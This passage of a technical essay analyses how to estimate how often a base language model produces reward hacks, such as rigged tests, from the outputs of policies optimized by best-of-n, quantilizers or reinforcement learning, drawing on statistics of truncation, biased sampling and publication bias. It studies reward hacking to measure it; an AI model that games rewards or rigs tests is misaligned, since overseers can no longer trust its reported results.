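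These limits assume independent draws, which is a fair description of repeated sampling from a fixed model with a fixed prompt. The assumption fails when candidates share work, for example when several agents build on the same draft or an evolutionary search generates new candidates from earlier winners. In the extreme case where all n candidates are copies of one response, h equals p for any n.

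Weaker limits on p hold even if the candidates are not independent. The chance that at least one of n candidates is a hack is still at most np, so p is at least h/n. By the same argument for honest responses, 1 − p is at least (1 − h)/n. For h = 0.9 and n = 100, p lies between 0.009 and 0.999. Without independence, the lower limit falls from 0.023 to 0.009, while the upper limit, which was already almost uninformative, barely changes.

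### Quantilizers and the KL bound

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is an optimizer designed to limit how far selection can go. It ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. It makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

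Adding up this inequality over all the hacks gives h ≤ p/q, or

p ≥ qh.

If a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of base outputs hacks 90% of the time, at least 0.9% of the base outputs are hacks. The share is exactly 0.9% when every hack lies inside the top 1%. By the same argument, at least 0.1% of the base outputs are honest, so the share of hacks is at most 1 − q(1 − h) = 99.9%, where q is the fraction the quantilizer draws from and h is its hack rate. Best-of-100 gives the same range of 0.9% to 99.9% without assuming independence, because it also can't make any response more than 100 times as probable.

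Real quantilizers may not obey the bound exactly. Carey built some by training neural networks to imitate the top-ranked demonstrations of human play in three simulated environments. An imperfect imitator can take some actions more than 1/q times as often as the players did, so p ≥ qh may not hold. One environment was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers gamed the score less than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the players in only one environment.

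For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, nobody chooses n or q, but developers often measure the KL divergence from the base policy. This also limits p. Sort all responses into hacks and honest responses. The divergence then splits into

D(π‖π₀) = h log(h/p) + (1 − h) log[(1 − h)/(1 − p)] + h·D₁ + (1 − h)·D₀.

The first two terms compare the overall share of hacks before and after optimization. D₁ is the divergence between the new and old distributions of responses among hacks, and D₀ is the same among honest responses. Neither can be negative, so the full divergence is at least the sum of the first two terms. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which grouping outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the inequality to bound the divergence of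 best-of-n.

If the optimized policy always hacks, h = 1 and the two terms reduce to log(1/p). The bound becomes

p ≥ exp(−D).

A divergence of 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) implies a p of at least 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000. The bound is exact, so p can be calculated from D, if the hacks keep the same relative probabilities they had in the base, as in the earlier example of an all-hack policy. An article by OpenAI describes one way to get such a policy: sample from the base repeatedly until the response lands in a chosen subset, here the set of hacks.

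The bound weakens quickly when some outputs stay honest. With D at 10 nats, the floor under p is about 0.00001 for h = 0.9 and 5 in 10 billion for h = 0.5. D is the divergence over the whole output, which is easy to confuse with the divergence per token, the unit of text that a model writes at each step. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. At 100 nats the floor has 43 zeros after the decimal point, so the bound is usually too weak to be useful for long agent sessions.

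For best-of-n, researchers often replaced the measured divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is an upper limit and that the true divergence can be far lower. In their example with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2. If the higher-scoring response is the hack, exp(−log 2) gives the correct base rate of 1/2. At n = 60,000, the formula gives 10 nats and so a floor of 0.000045 on the base rate, which is valid but 11,000 times lower than the true rate.

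In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) give some support for treating a reinforcement learning run with divergence D as best-of-n with n near exp(D), but their result doesn't justify putting that n into the formula for h. They proved that best-of-n and the ideal policy with a capped divergence become close for long outputs, if each token depends on a limited context and the reward is a sum of local rewards. Close means that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the output's length, goes to zero, so the total divergence can still grow. The proof also doesn't cover a single pass-or-fail grade for a whole program, because that isn't a sum of local rewards.

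### Why true reward can rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of what selection does to true quality are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n they fitted

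R = d(α − βd), where d = √D,

with α and β depending on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve from best-of-n sampling and used far more KL divergence to achieve the same amount of optimization, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare optimizers. A reinforcement learning run at 10 nats may have optimized much less than best-of-60,000 sampling, which has about the same divergence.

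A fall in the average gold score does not determine how many responses are hacks. A drop of 0.1 could mean that one response in ten lost a full point or that every response lost a tenth of a point. Later theory explains the shape of the curve and why p cannot be inferred from it.

Rank the base policy's outputs by proxy score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and assume no ties. Khalaf and colleagues use the fact that best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1), which is its selection weight. If a(u) is the share of hacks among outputs at that rank, then

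p = ∫ a(u) du and h = ∫ a(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The base rate is a plain average over all ranks, while h is dominated by the top ones. At n = 64, only the top 6.4% of outputs become more probable. An output at the 90th percentile becomes about 12 times less probable, and one at the median practically disappears. Hacks in the lower half could double or vanish without any visible effect on h, although p would change. Someone who knows the weights can sometimes correct for them, but not where they are practically zero.

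Replacing a(u) with the average true reward at each rank gives the average true reward after selection. Suppose a better proxy score means better work over most of the range, but the very top is full of hacks. As n grows, the winner is at first less likely to be a poor output and then more likely to be a hack, so average true reward rises and then falls. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only in the top few percent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. If that region is the top 5%, the winner at n = 50 comes from it 92% of the time.

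They describe four patterns as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Their theorem states that average true reward changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If true reward is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else, its average is 0.30 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The usual rise and fall follows if true reward has a single peak when plotted against proxy rank. Without such a condition, a test at n = 25 is a poor guide to true reward at n = 1,000.

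The kind of response that scores highest depends on the tails of the score distributions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy score as true quality plus an independent error, and study the effect of selecting only responses above a rising threshold. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and true quality has a sufficiently lighter one, then a huge score most likely comes from one huge error. As the threshold rises, the selected responses end up no better on average than unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without bound.

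Rare hacks can therefore make up most of the highest scorers under one scoring rule and almost none under another, even with the same p. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an enormous average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing an output with an extreme score. Such a policy has a tiny hack rate h, so neither a low hack rate nor a low divergence shows that the average score is trustworthy.

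Their tests on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model suggested that the reward model Starling 7B has light tails. A sample of that size would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. They found only modest gains from text that the chat model would almost never write. They acknowledge that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. A bounded reward rules out their heavy-tailed result but not hacking, as the rigged tests in *SimHack* show.

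A small average error in the reward model does not protect a system from selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error ε² on the base policy's responses, and prove that best-of-n can still get worse once n passes a threshold. This error also limits the base rate of hacks, p. If the reward model overrates every hack by at least Δ, hacks alone contribute at least pΔ² to ε², so p is at most ε²/Δ². For example, a mean squared error of 0.001 and a Δ of 0.5 allow a base rate of up to 0.004. At that rate, if hacks always outscore other responses, best-of-1,000 selects a hack 98% of the time. This limit is rarely needed, though, because measuring ε² requires knowing the true quality of a sample of base responses, and someone with those labels could usually count the hacks directly.

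The amount of data used to train the scorer also matters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the approach of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Two companies could therefore start from the same base policy, and so the same p, apply the same amount of optimization, and still get different hack rates because one had a better-trained scorer.

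### Measuring the hack rate at several values of n

Running the same system at two values of n can show whether the simple formula applies. If hacks always win, doubling n squares the share of honest outputs, so a system with h = 0.47 at n = 64 should have h = 0.72 at n = 128. A lower figure means that honest responses sometimes win. Someone who doesn't know n can still double it by running the system twice and keeping the higher-scoring answer. If the formula holds, though, they learn only the product np, not p.

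Measurements at small n narrow the range of possible p far more than measurements at large n. Suppose a laboratory finds h = 0.9 at n = 100, which allows any p between 0.023 and 0.999. If it then finds h = 0.1 at n = 2, the second result alone puts p between 0.051 and 0.316. In principle, exact hack rates at every n from 2 upwards would determine p, because they fix a(u) at practically every rank. A few noisy measurements at large n leave a(u) poorly determined at the lower ranks.

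The OpenAI article describes a method that estimates h for every n up to N from a single batch of N candidates. The method ranks the candidates by proxy score from worst to best and considers every subset of size n. The candidate at rank i has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum of these fractions over the hacks in the batch estimates h. At n = 1, each candidate has a weight of 1/N, so the sum is the share of hacks in the batch, which estimates p.

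A laboratory that keeps its rejected candidates therefore already has a sample from the base policy and only has to label it. If it keeps only the selected candidates, p could lie anywhere within the limits above. For reinforcement learning, the equivalent of n = 1 is sampling from the checkpoint where training started, on the same prompts.

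## Truncation and selection models

In 1897 the British statistician Francis Galton tried to work out the speed of American trotting horses. His records covered only horses that had trotted a mile in two and a half minutes or less while pulling a cart and driver, so he did not know how many slower horses there were. He assumed that the times of all the horses followed a bell curve, and estimated its mean and spread from the recorded times.

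Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, retell the case as an early example of truncation. Data are truncated when an observer sees only the cases inside some set, called the survival set, and does not know how many fell outside. If the observer knows that number, the data are censored.

Someone who sees only an optimized policy is in a position similar to Galton's. The base policy's outputs correspond to all the horses, and the optimizer keeps the outputs with high proxy reward. The analogy is exact for a filter that keeps every response above a cutoff score and deletes the rest. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning instead change the probability of each response, so they require the weighting methods described later.

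If the filter logged how many responses it deleted, the data would be censored rather than truncated. Suppose the filter keeps a share κ of the base outputs, and a share h of the kept outputs are hacks. The deleted responses could all be honest or all be hacks, so the base rate p lies between κh and κh + (1 − κ). If the filter keeps 90% of outputs and a fifth of the kept outputs are hacks, p is between 18% and 28%. If it keeps only 1%, with the same h, the range is 0.2% to 99.2%. To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume something about the deleted responses.

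### Known filters

Daskalakis and colleagues assumed a Gaussian population in any number of dimensions d. Their algorithm receives the survivors and can check whether any given point belongs to the survival set, which must contain at least some fixed share of the population, such as 1%. It guesses a mean and covariance, simulates draws from that guess, discards those outside the set, compares the rest with the real survivors, and adjusts the guess. They proved that the algorithm comes within ε of the true parameters with about d²/ε² samples, roughly as many as the task requires without truncation.

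The method works because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, so its exact shape over any small region determines the whole curve. With finite data, however, truncated samples from different populations can look similar. Daskalakis and colleagues plotted 1,000 points from each of two populations, one with twice the standard deviation of the other, after truncating both to the same small box, and left the reader to guess which was which.

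The method could apply to policies. Suppose honest responses have proxy scores with a mean of 0, hacks have a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the filter keeps scores above 2. It then keeps 2.3% of honest responses and 50% of hacks. If half of the survivors are hacks, the base policy must have produced about 22 honest responses for each hack, so p is about 4.4%. An analyst who knew only the cutoff could fit the two curves to the survivors and reach the same answer.

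The answer depends on the assumed curves. Suppose instead that 90% of the honest responses crash and score far below the rest, while the other 10% follow the same curve as before. The survivors look the same, but there are about 220 honest responses for each hack, and p is 0.45%. This case is realistic because crashes are common in coding tasks.

### Unknown filters

Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that accurate estimation can be impossible if the analyst doesn't know the survival set. If the unknown set contains a share α of a one-dimensional Gaussian, no method can guarantee an estimate of that Gaussian within a total variation distance of (1 − α)/2. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For α = 1%, the bound is 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1.

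The proof constructs two populations whose survivors look alike. Their bell curves overlap only slightly, and the area that lies under both curves is α. The survival set for the first population is built by deciding separately whether to include each point on the line. Where the second curve is higher, the point is included. Where it is lower, the point is included with a probability equal to the ratio of the second curve's height to the first's. The survivors then follow the lower of the two curves at every point. Swapping the curves' roles gives a survival set for the second population whose survivors follow the same lower curve. The match would fail only if the same value came up twice, because a fixed set treats a value the same way every time, and repeated values practically never occur in a continuous distribution.

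The theorem's reference to infinitely many samples needs some care. Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, proved that truncation to any two fixed sets of sufficient mass can't make very different Gaussians look the same, because it can shrink the distance between them only by a factor that depends on α. The parameters are therefore identified for each fixed set, meaning that unlimited truncated samples would determine them. However, no sample size is large enough for every possible set, because for any sample size there is a set so finely broken up that the sample fails to reveal its structure.

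Kontonis and colleagues showed that the parameters are recoverable if the unknown set is simple. One of their measures of simplicity is the VC dimension of a family of sets, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2. An interval can pick out either, both or neither of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. The number of samples needed is about

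VC/ε + d²/ε²,

so a simple family adds little to the cost of the ordinary problem. For each candidate Gaussian, their method finds the set in the family that contains all the survivors and has the least probability, and it then keeps the combination that fits best.

Complicated families require prohibitively many samples. Kontonis and colleagues constructed one for which even estimating the mean to within one standard deviation takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples, which is about a million for d = 40 and 10^15 for d = 100.

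Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, extended the positive results to all Gaussians and some other families of distributions. They also gave fast algorithms for truncation sets that are boxes or half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary). *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (2026) reduces the number of samples required for half-spaces to roughly the number required without truncation. Finding the set is often the hard part. In *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026), this step takes most of the computation, and an analyst who already knows the set can skip it.

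Without a Gaussian or similar assumption, survivors alone usually do not reveal even where the boundary is. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) notes that earlier work had ruled out learning the boundary from survivors alone for almost every interesting family of regions, including half-planes. It proves that the boundary can be learned with extra samples from a reference distribution, provided that every outcome with non-negligible probability under the true distribution also has non-negligible probability under the reference. An outsider studying a policy might use a similar public model as the reference. This could reveal which responses the optimizer tends to keep, but not how often the original base policy produced the others.

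Language-model responses are also discrete sequences rather than real numbers, which can make the inference harder. *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2026) considers strings of independent yes-or-no values in which any two strings that survive truncation differ in at least k places. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as exp(kR/2)/k², where R limits how strongly each value can favour yes or no. With R = 1, increasing k from 10 to 40 raises this lower bound about 200,000-fold. The bound doesn't apply directly to language models, because the tokens of a response are not independent. But a filter that keeps only a few very different programs creates a similar problem, because no intermediate programs survive to connect them.

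### Weights instead of a cutoff

Most optimizers favour some responses without deleting the others, which produces what statisticians call a biased sample. *Sieve estimates for biased survival data* (Sun and Wang, 2006) gives a medical example. In a Michigan study of the rare disease scleroderma, patients diagnosed in 1980–1985 seemed to live longer than those diagnosed in 1986–1991, although treatment should have improved. Hospital records did not always go back to 1980, and doctors had forgotten some early patients, so patients from the first period were more likely to enter the study if they were still alive.

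Sun and Wang write the distribution of the observed data as the true distribution times a weight, divided by a constant. For policies this becomes

π(y) = w(y) · π₀(y) / κ,

where π₀ is the base policy, π the optimized policy, w(y) the selection weight of response y, and κ the average weight under the base policy. Adding up over hacks and over honest responses gives

h/(1 − h) = [p/(1 − p)] · (W₁/W₀),

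where W₁ is the average weight of the base policy's hacks and W₀ that of its honest responses. If 90% of an optimized policy's outputs are hacks, p is 50% if optimization favoured hacks 9 to 1, and 0.1% if it favoured them 9,000 to 1.

Sun and Wang show that the same ambiguity affects the whole distribution. Doubling a response's weight and halving its base probability leaves the observed data unchanged, apart from a constant. One biased sample therefore can't identify both the weights and the base policy.

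If the weights are known, the correction is simple. Each observation counts in inverse proportion to its weight, so

estimated p = (sum of 1/w over the hacks) / (sum of 1/w over all outputs).

*Testing Independence under Biased Sampling* (Tenzer, Mandel and Zuk, 2019) gives the general version of this estimator and traces it to the statistician Yehuda Vardi. Suppose a sample contains 90 hacks, each with a weight of 50, and 10 honest responses, each with a weight of 0.5. The hacks contribute 90/50 = 1.8 and the honest responses contribute 10/0.5 = 20, so the estimate of p is 1.8/(1.8 + 20), or 8.3%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the estimate.

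The method requires a positive weight wherever the base policy has positive probability, a condition known as overlap. Gill and Wellner stated in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models* (1986) that the data allow an estimate of the population only over the region where some weight is positive.

Several samples with different known weights can cover more of the population than one sample can. Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, found when such samples determine the population distribution uniquely. The condition can be checked with a diagram. In the large-sample version that Gill and Wellner use, each sample is a dot, a line joins two dots if some part of the population can appear in both samples, and the diagram must be connected. For example, no program can appear in both an archive of passing programs and a separate archive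 of failing ones. If the archives' sizes don't reflect how often programs pass, the base policy's pass rate can't be inferred from them. A third archive that draws on both kinds of program with known weights would connect the two.

For best-of-n, a laboratory can work out the weights without labelling any base outputs, because software can score and rank them automatically. A response at rank u in the base policy's score distribution has weight w = n·u^(n−1). Suppose hacks fill exactly the top 1% of ranks. Best-of-64 then returns hacks 47% of the time. Because the full weights are known, including the constant, the laboratory can estimate the base rate p by adding up 1/w over the hacks among the labelled winners and dividing by the number of labelled winners. With 1,000 labelled winners, it would estimate p as 1% with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, compared with about 0.3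 points from labelling 1,000 base outputs. But the method would still miss hacks in the lower half of the ranks, where the weights are practically zero.

### When the weights are unknown

Sun and Wang list two ways to proceed when the weights are unknown. One is to use a second biased sample that shares members with the first. For example, two graders, A and B, might each pick responses from the same pool, with A picking 40% of the hacks that B picked and 2% of the honest responses that B picked. If the graders choose independently within each kind of response, A's selection probabilities are about 40% for hacks and 2% for honest responses, so A is about 20 times as likely to pick a given hack as a given honest response. If 90% of A's picks are hacks, p is about 31%. Two graders with the same blind spots would tend to pick the same hacks, which would make the estimate of A's selection probability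 for hacks too high and the estimate of p too low.

The other way is to assume a parametric form, a formula with a few unknown constants, for either the weights or the population. Even then, the data may not determine all the constants. Sun and Wang give the example of a population density proportional to exp(αt) and a weight proportional to exp(−βt). The observed density is then proportional to exp((α − β)t), so the data determine α − β but neither α nor β separately.

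An analyst who can only bound the weights can still bound p. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, study this for surveys where each person's chance of taking part is known only to lie within a range. Their main example is UK Biobank, a health study whose more than 500,000 participants differ from the general population in education and health, and a larger sample drawn in the same way would have the same bias.

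For hacks, the extreme cases are those in which every hack has the highest possible weight and every honest response the lowest, or the reverse. If the highest weight is B times the lowest, the odds p/(1 − p) lie between 1/B and B times the observed odds h/(1 − h). For h = 0.9 and B = 10, p is between 47% and 99%. For B = 1,000, it is between 0.9% and 99.99%. Tudball and colleagues similarly complain that the bounds from an earlier method by Aronow and Lee are often too wide to be useful.

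They narrow their bounds with facts about the population, such as the survey's response rate or averages from a census. A published pass rate for the base policy could play the same role. Suppose that optimization treats all passing responses alike, and that every hack passes. Then optimization changes how often the policy passes, but not the share of hacks among its passing responses, and

p = (base policy's pass rate) × (share of hacks among the optimized policy's passing responses).

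In the invented coding model from earlier, 0.01% of base responses pass and a fifth of those are hacks, which gives the correct p of 0.002%. The weak point is the assumption that training treats all passing responses equally. Reinforcement learning can strongly reinforce the first passing method it happens to find and neglect others that score just as well.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

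For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, theory supplies the weights. The ideal optimum, given earlier, multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/τ), where r is its proxy reward and τ the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, for a given prompt, all hacks earn the reward r₁ and all honest responses earn r₀. Then W₁/W₀ is exp((r₁ − r₀)/τ), and the equation for the odds becomes

h/(1 − h) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp((r₁ − r₀)/τ).

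The logit of a probability x is log[x/(1 − x)], the logarithm of its odds. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

logit p = logit h − (r₁ − r₀)/τ.

With a reward gap of 1, τ = 0.1 and h = 0.957, logit h is 3.1 and the correction is 10. Logit p is therefore −6.9, and p is about 0.001. The table shows the effect of using the wrong value of τ.

| Assumed τ | Correction (gap/τ) | Inferred p |
|---|---|---|
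| 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.00008 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.13 |

Overestimating τ by 20%, as 0.12 instead of 0.10, makes the estimate of p five times too high. Sampling error in h matters much less here. With 1,000 outputs, the 95% interval for h would be about 0.944 to 0.970, which gives an estimate of p between 0.0008 and 0.0014.

If a sample contains no honest outputs, the observed h is 1, its logit is infinite, and the formula gives no estimate of p. The sample still sets a lower limit on p, but no upper limit. If 1,000 outputs are all hacks, the true honest share is probably below 0.3%, and with a correction of 10 this puts p above about 1.5%.

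Stronger optimization makes such samples more likely. With p = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, the correction is 20 and only about 1 output in 486,000 is honest. Estimating that share well would take millions of outputs. As with best-of-10,000, sampling the base policy directly would take far fewer.

### The harmonic-mean estimator

The same difficulty arises in another form in Bayesian statistics. A prior distribution describes beliefs before seeing the data, and a likelihood measures how well each hypothesis predicts the data. The posterior distribution is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant called the marginal likelihood. The ideal optimum has the same form, with the base policy as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the likelihood and the optimized policy as the posterior.

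In 1994 Michael Newton and Adrian Raftery proposed estimating the marginal likelihood from posterior samples alone, by taking the harmonic mean of their likelihoods (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). The justification, which Tenzer and colleagues also use, is that by the law of large numbers the average of 1/w in a biased sample approaches 1/κ, where w is the weight and κ is its average in the original population. The statistician Radford Neal later called this estimator the worst Monte Carlo method ever. The average reciprocal depends on hypotheses with tiny likelihoods, because their reciprocals are huge, but a posterior sample hardly ever contains them.

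The example with p = 0.001 and τ = 0.05 shows how the estimator fails. Suppose hacks receive a reward of 1 and honest responses receive 0. A sample of 10,000 outputs from the optimized policy has a 98% chance of containing only hacks. Every weight is then exp(20), so the harmonic mean is also exp(20), or about 485 million. The true κ is about 485,000, so the estimate is 1,000 times too high. In general, a sample containing only hacks makes the estimate too high by a factor of about 1/p, and p is the number the analyst is trying to find. The calculated error margin is zero because all the weights in the sample are equal.

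Even mild selection can make estimates unstable. In best-of-2, a winner at rank u has a weight of 2u, and the variance of 1/w among winners is infinite, because the integral of 1/(2u) from 0 to 1 diverges. An estimate that divides by the sum of 1/w can jump whenever a very low-ranked winner appears. The earlier best-of-64 estimate avoids this only because it divides by the number of winners and all the hacks had high ranks.

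### How real training departs from the ideal

The logit formula applies to each prompt separately and assumes that the policy has converged to the optimum. A training run stops after a set number of steps, often well before it converges. If the run has covered only half of the distance in log-odds, applying the full correction of 10 makes the inferred odds about 150 times too low. A run with no KL penalty has no finite correction, since τ is zero.

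The logit formula requires a single fixed reward gap, but the gap may also change during training. GRPO, the algorithm in the *SimHack* experiment, divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same problem. If one of eight attempts passes and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the gap after this division is about 3. If four pass, it is 2.

Chance matters too, because training can only reinforce the responses it samples. Two of Deng and colleagues' runs differed only in the order of the problems, yet the formula, applied to both at the same step, could give two different base rates for the same base policy. In Lyu and colleagues' run without planted patterns, the few hacks never spread, although under the ideal solution any reward advantage makes hacks more common.

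A neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately. An update that makes one rigged test more likely can also change the probability of other rigged tests, honest solutions in a similar style, and answers to other prompts. Two responses with the same reward can therefore end up with very different selection weights.

Anyone with access to both models can avoid these assumptions by computing w(y) for each sampled response as the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The correction then holds for any training method, as long as the sample covers the responses that matter. But they could also sample from the base policy directly, so the ratio is mainly useful for hacks too rare to find that way.

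### Publication bias

Research on publication bias, where journals act as the filter, is the closest thing to a practical success in this area. In *Sampling models for selective inference*, García Rasines and Young (2025) describe several teams studying an effect that is actually zero. Only those whose first test comes out positive publish, so the literature reports an effect that does not exist. García Rasines and Young call inference with a fully unknown selection function "ill-posed", so methods for correcting publication bias have to assume something about what journals select.

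Larry Hedges developed some of the earliest of these methods in the 1980s and early 1990s. His later models assume that true effects follow a bell curve across studies and that the chance of publication depends on the p-value in steps, for example one chance below 0.05 and another above. If some non-significant results reach print, we can estimate how strongly journals select against them from how far they fall short of the number the bell curve predicts. In Sun and Wang's terms, these models assume a parametric form for both the population and the weights.

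Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy (2019) showed how to estimate the relative chances of publication with fewer assumptions about the true effects. One approach compares precise and imprecise studies. If true effects are unrelated to precision and journals don't select, the results of imprecise studies should have the same distribution as those of precise studies, with more noise added, so gaps in that distribution indicate selection. The other uses systematic replications, which are published whatever their results.

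Z-curve, a method developed by Jerry Brunner and Ulrich Schimmack, comes closest to estimating a share before selection. It uses only significant results, and a later version estimates what share of all the studies researchers ran was significant. Each result is a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a study is significant if its z-score is above 1.96 in either direction. If every true effect is zero, 5% of studies are significant, and only 20% of those have z-scores beyond 2.58. If every study has an 80% chance of significance, 73% of the significant ones have z-scores beyond 2.58. Z-curve can therefore use the published z-scores to estimate how many studies failed to reach significance, even though it has no data from those studies.

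Two features of significance tests, both absent from Galton's problem with slow horses, make this possible. First, under sampling theory, a z-score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so the analyst knows the shape of the noise in advance. Second, even a study of a non-existent effect reaches significance 5% of the time, so if journals publish significant results, no group of studies is completely missing from the literature.

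Critics object that the models' estimates depend on assumptions that real journals and researchers violate. Blakeley McShane and colleagues argued in 2016 that analysts should use selection models mainly to see how results change under different assumptions, and less to produce a single corrected figure. P-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is significant, is a particular difficulty because it changes the results themselves, whereas the models assume that selection only determines which results appear. Estimates of the share before selection are also sensitive to the number of weak studies, because few of them pass selection.

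These objections apply more strongly to policies. Reinforcement learning is closer to p-hacking than to a journal's filter, because it changes the policy that produces later outputs. No sampling theory determines the spread of proxy scores, and when the reward is pass or fail, every surviving output has the same score, so there is no distribution shape to fit. Failed responses also have no guaranteed 5% chance of passing. A program that crashes may never pass, so any number of such programs could be missing. These methods also mostly treat studies as independent, but outputs of one trained model share a training history.

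Even a perfect equivalent of z-curve would estimate the base policy's pass rate rather than its hacking rate. Z-curve estimates the share of studies that were significant before selection, and a study's significance depends only on its z-score. Whether a passing response is a hack can't be determined from its score. Estimating the hacking rate would therefore also require labelling the passing responses and assuming that optimization had not changed the proportion of hacks among them.

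Andrews and Kasy's approaches transfer better. A replication corresponds to a fresh draw from the base policy on the same prompt. A company that has deleted its base policy but kept its logs could adapt their comparison of precise and imprecise studies. If it had varied n at random between prompts, average p would be the same at every n, so differences in h would reflect selection alone. The company could then estimate how hacks and honest responses rank against each other, and use the results at small n to narrow the range for p.

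## Winner's-curse corrections

Publication-bias methods are meant to reconstruct the studies that a filter removed. Winner's-curse corrections are a related set of methods for estimating how much a selected result's score overstates its true value.

The standard example comes from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their figures. A decision maker compares three options, each worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which on average is 0.85 even though the option is worth zero. With ten options the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

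Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because B's identity doesn't depend on the estimates. A's overestimate therefore averages at least zero.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 figure, replacing the 0.22 that a simulation error produced in the 2006 paper. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a grader overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no further bias.

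Best-of-n with a noisy grader is subject to the winner's curse. If an AI judge scores the same response slightly differently each time, the response that beats 999 others probably scored above its own average by chance.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for how true values vary between options. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and that measurement noise has variance σ². The best estimate for an option with score x is then

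m + α(x − m), where α = s²/(s² + σ²).

The factor α is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If m is 0 and α is 0.5, a score of 3 shrinks to 1.5.

A reader's comment below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) describes a case where shrinking the estimates changes the decision. One box certainly holds 50 gold coins. Nine other boxes are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the box marked 60 would be a mistake. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences, so α is 0.07 and the formula shrinks the 60 to 49.4, below the certain 50.

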